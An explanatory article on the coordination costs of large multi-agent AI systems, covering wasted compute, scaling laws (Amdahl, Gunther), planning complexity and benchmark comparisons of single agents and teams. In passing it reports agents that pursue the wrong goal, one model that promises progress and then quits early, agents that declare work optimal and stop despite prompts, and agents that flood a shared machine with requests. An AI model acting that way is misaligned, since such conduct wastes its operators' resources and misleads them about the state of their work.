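# Why very large groups of AI agents are hard to coordinate: bureaucracy, incentives and wasted compute

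## What is a large multi-agent AI system, and when is its compute wasted?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time and exchange messages or change shared material. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the state of a task, takes a step such as editing a file or running a test, reads the result and takes the next step, without a person approving each one. AI developers now run groups of hundreds or thousands of agents. A group that large can use a great deal of computing power and make hardly any progress toward its goal, because the agents repeat one another's work, undo it, discuss it at length, or pursue something slightly different from what the person in charge wanted.

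Suppose a railway wants new software for selling tickets, and its developer puts 100 agents on the job. Each agent takes one piece of the program, such as the timetable search, the seat map, payments or refunds. The developer measures the compute they use in tokens, the units of text (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes. Each agent also has its own context, which is the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Agents do not share context, so the agent on refunds has no access to what the agent on payments decided unless the decision arrives in a message or in a file that it opens. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) treats acting on a partial, local view as a basic property that such teams share with networks of computers.

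### Four ways to arrange 100 agents

The simplest arrangement is a set of independent copies. Each agent gets the same job, or its own part of a job, and sees only its instructions and its own work. For example, each of the 100 agents might write the whole ticket program, and then a checker keeps the version that scores highest. Developers call this best-of-N.

A flat team has no manager, and its agents share progress through a common forum or log. An agent that reads the posts sees what the others chose to share, but not the work behind it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a flat team of 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and they all shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate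 arbiter agent ruled on whether each flaw was real and new. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller group of nine Claude agents that worked on an AI safety research problem for 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

Many developers prefer a planner with workers. The planner, also called an orchestrator or manager, divides the goal into parts and assigns them to the workers. Each worker sees its own assignment, while the planner sees all the assignments and the workers' reports, which usually leave out much of what the workers did. With 99 workers on the ticket program, those reports alone could take up much of the planner's context.

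A tree of planners relieves that pressure. One planner at the top might direct nine others, each with ten workers, for a total of 100 agents. The top planner then reads nine summaries instead of 99 reports, but no agent has a detailed view of the whole. If a worker on payments discovers that the railway sells some tickets in two currencies, the news must pass through three planners to reach a worker on refunds, and each planner may shorten it.

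### Why developers use so many

One reason is speed. In October 2026, OpenAI and two research partners reported running thousands of agents at once to analyze data from millions of mouse brain cells, with each agent studying the effect of one genetic change. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*, the agents finished in 32 minutes, and the team estimated that the same review would take months to a year by hand.

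That study also illustrates the limits of a single context. On the largest workload, one agent cited 11 scientific references, while the distributed agents cited more than 700. Human experts who did not know which method had produced each report preferred the distributed version 75% of the time. The reference count shows how much literature the agents covered, not whether they were right, and the findings still need testing in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes the mechanism. An agent that does five unrelated subtasks in a row carries the text of the first four into the fifth, whereas five separate agents each start without that text.

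On a hard problem nobody can list the necessary steps beforehand, so developers also use several agents to try different strategies. Epoch AI cites Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent directs several others. It outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test, but it used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat. Epoch AI attributes many of the gains of such systems to the extra tokens, so the 90.2% doesn't measure the effect of teamwork alone.

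About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, as Soni reported for Reuters that September in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from that month, or roughly a thousand a day for each running agent. These agents shared a platform but were not all one team. The largest figure for a single goal is the roughly 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran on a famous mathematics problem, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, rightly objects that all such figures count the agents that ran without showing what the additional ones contributed.

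### Compute that buys nothing

Compute is wasted if the result would have been no worse without it. If two agents write the same refund calculator, the developer could delete either copy without loss, but not both, so only one copy is waste. There are five kinds of wasted compute.

Duplicated work is the plainest kind of waste. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment that had agents build a game together, 18 of 30 agents named their branch, a separate line of changes to the code, "mvp-game-loop". That suggests that most of the group had set out to build the same first piece. Duplication can also happen over time. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich's 2026 essay in the magazine Asterisk, follows the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents with their own computers and a group chat pursue shared goals. The agents write documents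 about what they have learned, don't go back to them, and later learn the same lessons again.

An agent's sound work can be lost when another agent undoes it. Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of up to five agents twenty programming subtasks. When the agents chose their own subtasks, two or more sometimes edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other's changes. Sometimes an agent also replaced a whole file that a teammate had written in an earlier round.

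Excess coordination is harder to identify, because a group needs some coordination. Coordination overhead is the compute used for assigning, reporting, waiting, merging and discussing, as a share of the compute used for the task itself. A message that stops two agents from overwriting each other's work is part of this overhead and worth the compute it uses, while excess coordination changes nothing. Mieczkowski and colleagues counted "idle rounds", in which agents sent messages and used tokens but completed no task, and found more of them in teams that had to divide the work among themselves than in teams with assignments fixed in advance. Anthropic saw a much cruder form when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents set up small programs that requested a turn 30 times a second, and one run had 2.4 million requests for 117 accepted jobs, or more than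 20,000 per job. Automated requests like these mainly use the shared machine's capacity rather than tokens, but they are still coordination.

Agents can also work hard on the wrong goal. During a fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the AI Village agents worried that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, and they put more effort into ways of verifying the campaign than into reaching donors. Kozobarich notes that outreach was difficult for them because they had rules against contacting strangers. Even so, they treated a lack of proof as the main obstacle to donations.

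Finally, agents can keep working after further work has stopped being useful. An agent with an open-ended goal has no clear sign that it has finished, and one of the Village's Claude models wrote that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping." Without that sign, an agent can also stop too early. After a run of broken sessions, another model in the Village promised progress and then quit 80 minutes early, so an instruction to stop sooner would have harmed it, even though the same instruction would have helped the first model.

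### A busy day on the ticket program

The numbers in this example are invented. Each of the 100 agents uses 10 million tokens in a day, so the group uses 1 billion. The developer then reviews the day's record and sorts the tokens by what the agents used them for, counting each token once even if it fits two categories.

| What the tokens went on | Millions of tokens | Would the program be worse without it? |
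|---|---|---|
| Code and tests that the finished program uses | 120 | Yes |
| Messages that prevented clashes or passed on needed facts | 50 | Yes |
| Failed attempts that were worth making | 30 | See below |
| Duplicated work: several agents each write the code that handles dates | 200 | No |
| Undone work: a change to the payments database wipes out finished refund code | 180 | No |
| Excess coordination: status reports on which nobody acts | 200 | No |
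| Wrong goal: an order to "make booking easy" becomes "cut the number of clicks", and agents remove the step where passengers check the date | 140 | No |
| Work after returns stopped: making a seat search faster when it already answers at once | 80 | No |

Every agent was busy all day, yet 800 million of the 1,000 million tokens they used were wasted. Coordination took 250 million tokens and everything else took 750 million, so a monitor that separates coordination from work would show an overhead of one third, which might look healthy. Three quarters of the wasted tokens went into code and tests that resemble the useful ones, and the monitor would count them as work.

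The developer may still have been right to use 100 agents. A lone agent would have needed the 120 million tokens of useful code and perhaps the 30 million of failed attempts, which would take 15 days at 10 million tokens a day. The group finished 15 times as fast and used about 6.7 times as many tokens. A railway that needed the program quickly might accept that trade-off, and a single agent might never have managed the whole program within its context. But 100 agents were only 15 times as fast as one, and better coordination could recover the difference.

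### Why a failed attempt may not be waste

A fair counterfactual test compares the results the developer could have expected, when the agent began, with and without the compute. If the test instead used knowledge that nobody had at that point, every failed experiment would count as waste, because the final program would be no worse if the agent had never run it.

Suppose the seat map needs a new method for keeping families together, and each of the 100 agents tries a different approach with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, though on average 95 of the agents will fail. Using only ten agents would avoid most of those failures, but it would also reduce the chance of finding a method to about 40%.

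This arithmetic holds only if the attempts are independent. If all 100 agents take the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5%, and 99 of the attempts are duplicates. A failed attempt is also more useful when other agents learn from it. Anthropic asked one group of agents to each build something impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that computes images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

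### How such a group differs from a company

A multi-agent system can have planners, workers and status reports like a human firm, and Anthropic even tried a prompt that made one agent the "CEO", but agents spend more effort on communication relative to the work itself. In a firm, an hour's meeting can direct weeks of work, so it makes sense to talk a good deal before building. Among agents, Anthropic judges that "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it", though it doesn't present this as a measured ratio. If an agent needs 4,000 tokens to explain the railway's fare rules to a colleague, and the colleague needs another 4,000 to make the correction, the first agent could have made the correction itself with half the tokens.

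Agents are also far easier to copy and reassign than employees. A developer can duplicate an agent that already has a railway's fare rules in its context, which the railway cannot do with its one expert on fares. Both copies start with the same knowledge, though they diverge from then on. The developer can also stop 60 agents at noon and give them another task without notice or severance pay. Agents have no salary, no promotion to win and no department to defend, so explanations of office bureaucracy that rest on personal ambition don't apply to them unless another cause takes ambition's place.

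Without careers, agents also miss some useful things that people develop over the years, such as specialised skills, reputations and memories of who let them down. After every 40 actions, an agent in the AI Village has to decide what to add to its memory file, which it condenses when the file gets too long. Its next session starts from that file, which may record that a problem is solved but omit the agent's doubts about the solution.

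## Why does the cost of coordination grow faster than the number of agents?

In the ticket example, 100 agents were only 15 times as fast as one. Part of the reason is that each new agent adds one worker but also a possible conversation with every agent already in the group.

A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, because each agent can pair with n−1 others and multiplying n by n−1 counts every pair twice. Ten agents make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 10,000 make about 50 million. Suppose each pair on the ticket program exchanges one message a day, which uses 200 tokens, and each agent still uses 10 million tokens a day in total. The messages take about 0.1% of the group's tokens with 100 agents and about 10% with 10,000, even though each pair still exchanges only one message a day.

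Few groups need every pair to talk. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, point out that the formula counts possible relationships, not messages sent. The agent working on the seat map may not need to coordinate with the agent working on refunds.

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Someone has to divide the work again, experienced staff have to stop work to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. On a late project, this extra work comes before the newcomers have produced much.

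The argument about training is weaker for agents, because a copy of an experienced agent starts with everything in the original's context. The other two problems remain. If a developer splits half-finished refund code between two agents, somebody still has to decide where one agent's part ends and how the parts fit together. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) extends Brooks's argument to people who each direct their own agents. In its model, better agents increase everyone's output, so each person has more of other people's work to integrate, and adding a person creates more coordination work than before. The paper predicts smaller teams as a result, but this prediction comes from theory, not measurement.

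### Work that has to wait its turn

Some delay would remain even if agents never had to exchange a message. Suppose one agent needs 100 hours for the ticket program, and five of those hours go to steps that must happen one after another, such as choosing the database layout before writing code that depends on it. If N agents split the other 95 hours evenly, the job takes 5 + 95/N hours. A hundred agents finish in 5.95 hours, 16.8 times as fast as one agent, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. The job takes at least five hours however many agents there are, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times.

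Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from dividing work among N agents. If a share s of the work must be done in sequence, the speed-up is 1/(s + (1−s)/N), which cannot exceed 1/s however many agents are added.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law to agents by adding a term for the efficiency of coordination. For a code review that is 80% parallel and loses 20% to overhead, it calculates speed-ups of 1.43 times with two agents, 3.08 with eight and 3.81 with 16, with a limit of five. These worked examples hold the overhead at 20% at any group size, so adding an agent always helps a little. If overhead instead grows with the number of pairs of agents, adding one can slow the work down.

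### How more agents can produce less

Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, sets out a formula that allows for this. His universal scalability law gives the output of N processors, compared with one, as

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N−1) + βN(N−1))

If β is zero, this is Amdahl's law, with α as the serial share. The effect of β is easier to see in the time that a fixed job takes. As a share of the time one agent would need, that is

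(1−α)/N + α + β(N−1)

Adding agents shrinks the (1−α)/N term, leaves α unchanged and increases the β(N−1) term. Output peaks at N = √((1−α)/β), where one more agent would shrink the first term by as much as it increases the last.

For illustration, take α = 0.05 and β = 0.0005. The peak is then near 44 agents.

| Agents | Pairs | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up under Gunther's law | Compute per unit of work, compared with one agent |
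|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 6.9 | 6.7 | 1.5 times |
| 44 | 946 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 4.1 times |
| 100 | 4,950 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 10.9 times |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 19.6 | 1.8 | 550 times |

With 100 agents, the developer gets less done than with 44 and pays for more than twice as many. Beyond 1,900 agents, the group would be slower than a single agent. The last column is based on Gunther's law and assumes that agents use tokens at a steady rate even while they wait. Agents that used no tokens while waiting would cost less.

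In a group of agents, α represents queueing, which Gunther calls contention. Agents wait when a repository accepts one change at a time, when they share a single test machine, or when one planner has to approve every assignment.

β stands for the effort of keeping everyone's information consistent. Suppose the agent on payments changes how the program stores a price. The agents on refunds, the seat map and the timetable search now rely on an outdated version, and each has to notice the change, read it and perhaps redo some work. If all N agents make such changes and each change affects the other N−1, the group has N(N−1) updates to absorb. Gunther lists online reservation systems among the applications that suffer from both problems. In the example β is only a hundredth of α, yet at 100 agents it costs just as much.

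Engineers estimate α and β by fitting the formula to measurements of a particular system, so values from one group of agents may not apply to another. Gunther derives the law for a worst case, in which all processors request the shared resource at the same time. Agents that finish their changes at different times would spend less time in the queue.

### The price of a low λ

Over a limited range, one number can summarise how much efficiency a group loses as it grows. If the rate of progress grows as N^λ, where N is the number of agents, then λ is the parallelisation exponent. At λ = 1, twice as many agents make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, 100 times as many agents make progress about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). Since they use 100 times as much compute per hour, each result takes about 6 times as much compute. In general, the compute per result grows as N^(1−λ).

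The 100 agents on the ticket program work 15 times as fast as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.59. Doubling the pace takes about 3.2 times as many agents at λ = 0.6 and ten times as many at λ = 0.3.

Assuming a fixed λ above zero can mislead a developer, because predicted output then keeps rising as agents are added and never peaks. Under Gunther's formula with the values above, λ is about 0.95 when the group starts to grow, 0.6 at ten agents, zero near 44 and negative after that. A developer who measured 0.6 around ten agents and assumed it would hold up to 1,000 would expect 1,000 agents to do about 106 times the work of one agent, while the formula predicts 1.8 times.

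### Planning is hard even when every agent wants the same thing

Messages and queues make a plan harder to carry out. Finding a good plan is also hard, even for agents with no conflicting interests. Researchers study this problem with a model called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

In a Markov decision process, the world is in some state, and an action moves it to another state with known probabilities and earns a reward. The process is partially observable if the agent receives only clues about the state, and decentralised if several agents each receive their own clues and choose their own actions but share one reward. A solution gives each agent a policy, a rule for what to do after every sequence of clues it might receive.

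Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper from 2000, that this problem is NEXP-complete over a finite number of steps, even with only two agents. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer could solve in exponential time if it could guess the right answer and only had to check it. No algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. In the worst case, the time most likely grows doubly exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

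*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) counts the possible policies for agents that each have two possible actions and receive one of two clues after each step. In a three-step task, an agent has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 possible histories at which it must choose, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies. Two agents have 128² = 16,384 joint policies. Over ten steps, each agent has 1,023 possible histories, and the number of joint policies for two agents has more than 600 digits. Doubling the number of agents squares the number of joint policies.

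A single agent with partial information also has an enormous number of policies, but its problem is probably easier (it is PSPACE-complete, and exact methods take exponential time). It can choose the best action for each history by working out what its clues imply about the world. With two agents, each must also consider what its partner will do, which depends on clues that only the partner has, so their choices have to be worked out together.

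The proof by Bernstein and colleagues uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each learn one position on a huge grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They avoid a penalty only if their two tiles could belong to the same valid pattern. To be certain of success, they must have agreed beforehand on a pattern for the entire grid. Programmers face a milder version of this problem when two of them write parts that have to fit together and neither can look at the other's code.

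Communication makes the problem easier. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, consider agents that all want exactly what is best for the team. Finding the best team policy is NEXP-complete if the agents cannot communicate, but PSPACE-complete if they can communicate freely. The second result assumes that messages use no resources and arrive instantly without errors, whereas AI agents use tokens and context for every message. Dividing the work into independent parts can also make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) proves that the problem is only NP-complete, a lower class of difficulty, if no agent's actions affect another agent's part of the world or its observations, and the agents' observations together reveal the full state.

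These results rule out a planner that quickly finds the best plan for every task. They don't show that the ticket program is one of the hard cases, or that good plans are rare. Even guaranteeing a plan close to the best is NEXP-hard. Yet *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) reports policies that scored within 1% of a proven upper limit on a box-pushing benchmark that ran for up to 100 steps. Its algorithm keeps the search manageable by considering only policies that depend on recent clues and by dropping unpromising candidates. Amato adds that most real problems are too hard to solve optimally even for a single agent.

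Language models face the same underlying difficulty. Amato cites a comparison by Agashe and colleagues in which language model agents matched several trained systems at Overcooked, a cooking game in which every player sees the whole kitchen. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with much hidden information, they scored about half as much as the strongest methods.

### How far the laws apply to language models

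Mieczkowski and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. On their most parallel tasks, the law limits five agents to a speed-up of 3.6 times. Teams of various sizes with assignments fixed in advance typically achieved a speed-up of about 2.2 times on these tasks. This was significantly below the limit, except for teams that used Claude Sonnet 4.6. On tasks made up mostly of dependent steps, teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent for a speed-up of only 1.13 times.

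When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median speed-up across all tasks was 0.88, which is slower than a single agent working alone. With fixed assignments, it was 1.36. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens without becoming faster. They did lose less time to slow teammates, because a free agent could take over unfinished work. The experiment did not test Gunther's law, and a team of five is too small to show a peak near 44 agents.

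Wu and colleagues tested groups of up to 32 agents on eight web programs, including one for booking movie tickets. The number of tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight agents and then rose. Beyond that size, total tokens grew faster than the group, as we would expect from Brooks's argument. But total tokens rose even while the number per agent was falling, so the results don't show that eight is the best size. Tokens per agent is also a measure that leaves out speed and program quality, and it doesn't separate coordination from other work.

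A larger group can finish more tasks in total while each agent becomes less effective. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) kept the number of rounds the same while doubling a group from 10 to 20 agents, which raised the number of pairs from 45 to 190. Most models completed more tasks overall, but agents struggled to answer requests and submit finished work in time. The paper's measure of efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini.

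*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports a peak in accuracy. On algebra questions, a model scored 60.78% with two agents, 72.55% with four and 64.71% with eight. The decline remained when the researchers held context length fixed, so they attribute it to coordination rather than overlong contexts. The evidence is thin, because the percentages fit a test of 51 questions, in which case the drop from four agents to eight is four questions.

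Posting updates to a shared log, instead of messaging in pairs, reduces how much agents write but not how much they read. If 100 agents each post one 200-token update, the group writes only 100 posts. But if every agent reads all the others' posts, each reads 19,800 tokens, and the group does 9,900 readings in total. With 10,000 agents, each would have to read about 2 million tokens per round, probably more than its context can hold. Agents can read less if they skip posts or rely on summaries, but the summaries may omit what they need.

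Better software can remove some of the repetition. Some systems send every agent the full text of shared documents again and again. *Token Coherence* (2026) proposes that agents fetch a document again only after it has changed, a method borrowed from the way processors keep their copies of data up to date. This saved 84–95% of the tokens in simulations, but has not yet been shown to do so with working agents.

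Routing messages through one coordinator also reduces the number of channels among n agents from roughly n² to roughly n, but it doesn't always reduce the number of tokens used. Wu and colleagues built such a team and compared it with MetaGPT, an earlier system of agents with specialised roles. Their team called on its agents 10 times, compared with 15 for MetaGPT, but used about four times as many tokens (7,637 against 1,896). It also completed 84% of the required work, compared with 51%, so some of the extra tokens went into a better program.

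The serial share of a job also varies, depending partly on how the developer divides the work. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), agents rebuilt a program called cookiecutter. Doing the work in sequence took 4,260 seconds and cost $1.80. Splitting it by file cut the time to 2,180 seconds but raised the cost to $2.37, while a method that accounted for how closely the files depend on one another took 1,693 seconds and cost $0.87. All three versions were far from finished, passing 59, 47 and 75 of 375 tests respectively.

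Amdahl's law also assumes a job of fixed size, but developers often add agents to take on more work. In the mouse-brain study, each agent examined one genetic change, so a larger group could examine more changes. Gustafson's law covers this case. If 5% of the running time is serial and the parallel work grows with the group, 100 agents do about 95 times as much as one in the same time. Gunther warns that such nearly proportional growth has been hard to achieve in practice. Dhrif (2025), in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration*, reports near-linear scaling up to 500 agents, but the tests used artificial conversations generated from templates, so they are weak evidence about agents that change the same program.

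*Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization* (2026) tests the effect of size more directly. Agents fixed bugs in programs made of modules, with clear rules for how the modules connect. On programs with four modules, the group needed an estimated 3.5 minutes and a single agent 2.4. With 32 modules, the group needed 4.1 minutes and the single agent 15.3, but the group's input cost was about twice as high. Slow checks reduced the group's advantage. With eight modules, the group was 1.43 times as fast as one agent if checking took no time, 1.04 times as fast with a one-minute delay, and slower with a five-minute delay.

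## Does adding agents improve the result?

A group of agents can finish sooner than one agent without producing anything better. Suppose the railway wants its ticket program to apply hundreds of odd fare rules correctly, and the developer has 10 million tokens to use. One agent could use all 10 million, or ten agents could use a million each. If the ten agents get more rules right, the improvement comes from how the developer divided the work. If each of the ten gets 10 million tokens, the group may do better only because it has ten times as much compute. Claude Research's gain also came with extra tokens.

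### One budget, five arrangements

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT compared a single agent with four kinds of team, trying to hold the budget fixed. Their preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025), covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A larger version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), covered 260 combinations across six benchmarks and three families of models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

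In an independent team, the agents worked alone and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had a planner and workers. In a decentralised team, the agents debated over several rounds. A hybrid team had a planner but also let workers message each other. Every arrangement used the same prompts and tools, and the single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for having no teammates.

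The table shows the single agent's average score and how much the best and worst kinds of team changed it, in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +6% | Independent, −11% |
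| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralised, −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but the results varied widely. Teams had an advantage on the Finance Agent benchmark because one worker could read company filings while another read the news and a third looked at operations, and the planner combined their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and lacked the capacity to examine them in depth.

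PlanCraft tasks don't divide this way. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the materials to the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work to do. The team spent its budget on coordination messages, which were longer than the task itself.

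### The price of coordination

A single agent took an average of 7.2 reasoning turns per task. Independent teams took 58% more turns in total, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Hybrid teams used about six times as many turns as the single agent, but their average success rate across all six benchmarks was slightly lower, at 45.2% compared with 46.6%. Decentralised teams had the highest average, at 47.7%.

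Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, a little more slowly than the number of pairs of agents. Their curve predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, though this extrapolates from much smaller teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more, much as Gunther's law predicts.

The study gave every system about 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but it also reports five times as many successes per token for the single agent as for the hybrid teams. Since their success rates were nearly equal, the hybrid teams must have used about five times as many tokens. The 4,800 tokens were probably a limit rather than the amount each system used. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their losses on PlanCraft count even more against them.

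### The 45% threshold

The published version mainly emphasizes that adding agents is unlikely to raise a benchmark score once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. A strong agent leaves the others fewer failures to correct, but their messages still use as much of the budget.

The threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), each of which paired a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Each case used only 20 tasks, so an individual score could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. Even when a single agent scores below 45%, a given team may not help. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored 34.4%, and centralised teams still did much worse.

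The rule may not apply when a team can use more compute than a single agent. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure facts on the web. R&D World (2026) lists BrowseComp scores from an Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% with several agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 84.3% to 88.5%. Both single-agent scores were already far above 45%. These scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from teamwork and how much from additional compute, but they show that a strong single agent can leave room for improvement.

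Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation with 20 parameters to predict a system's score from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as overhead. It explained about 37% of the variation in scores left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An equation with only the model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added almost nothing to the prediction. The full equation was better at ranking the arrangements, and it picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% by chance. Those cases came from the same benchmarks used to fit the equation, so it would probably be less accurate on a new kind of task.

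### Which early claims weakened

The December 2025 preprint reported an R² of 0.513 on four benchmarks. It also claimed that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. According to the revised text, these figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures in the agents' logs. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average and that rate couldn't even double. Teams failed only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, with independent teams failing 63.0% of the time on average.

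Once the equation included the other measures of coordination, the amplification factor had no statistically significant effect of its own. It still had a narrower effect, whose size depended on how well the single agent performed.

The preprint also found a large penalty for teams on tasks with many tools. The coefficient for that penalty shrank from −0.330 to −0.096 in the larger study, and Kim and colleagues now call it a directional pattern. Results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so 260 combinations drawn from six benchmarks provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

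The threshold has a similar weakness. After the stricter statistical correction, the best-supported finding is that a single agent's score predicts the whole system's score, which is unsurprising. A separate term in the equation measures whether adding agents helps less as the single agent gets better, and the evidence for that is only suggestive after the correction. The 15 correct predictions out of 16 support the threshold better than the equation does.

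### Messages can lose information

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (Stanford, 2026) capped thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Their agents answered questions that require linking several facts, such as who was mayor of the city where the designer of a certain bridge was born.

They begin with a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that the members of a team write from that context. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

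I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity tells us about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. A single agent with the full context could also write the same messages and reason from them alone, so its lowest achievable error rate is at least as good as the team's.

The proof assumes that one agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. On the ticket program, one agent might read 3,000 pages of fare rules while another reads the payment records. If both don't fit in one context, the agents' messages may contain facts that a single agent would not have had.

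Tran and Kiela tested five team designs. In the sequential design, agents worked on ordered steps and passed messages forward. The other four designs split the question into parallel parts, gave each agent a role such as solver or sceptic, had two agents debate, or had a judge pick one of several agents' independent answers. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

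| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate | Independent answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Tran and Kiela set aside the 100-token results because 100 tokens were too few for useful reasoning in either arrangement. From 500 tokens up, the single agent had the highest average score, but by 10,000 it had stopped improving and several teams had nearly caught up. Teams did score higher in some cases. With a cap of 5,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on the harder questions in a debate, compared with 41.9% alone and 45.5% alone with a prompt that encouraged longer thinking.

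In the records of individual answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions, while the reverse was true on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, and often drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply did not. Although both had the same cap, the team wrote about twice as much visible thinking on these questions, so the budget, if anything, favored the team.

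### When a single agent's context goes bad

The inequality no longer guarantees a single agent's advantage if that agent uses its context badly. Tran and Kiela deliberately damaged the context and compared one agent with a sequential team. When they replaced 30% of the text with random words, the single agent was still ahead. At 50% the gap had narrowed, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Blanking out words had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout, so a longer context alone did not give the team an advantage.

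*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) offers a more realistic test than filling an agent's context with random words. It measures long research sessions by the total tokens the agents read and write. The agents at first improved faster than repeated independent sampling, then fell behind it as their sessions grew. Several shorter sessions could therefore beat one long session with the same number of tokens. In one run, agents kept declaring their work optimal and waiting, despite prompts to continue. Restarting with a fresh context can help in such cases, but it doesn't require agents to communicate with each other.

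Giving a team of agents more compute doesn't always make it better than a single agent. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used an automated search to improve the instructions of a single agent and of a team, then tested both on 134 household tasks in a text-based world. The team used two to three times as much compute, but both completed 73.9% of the tasks.

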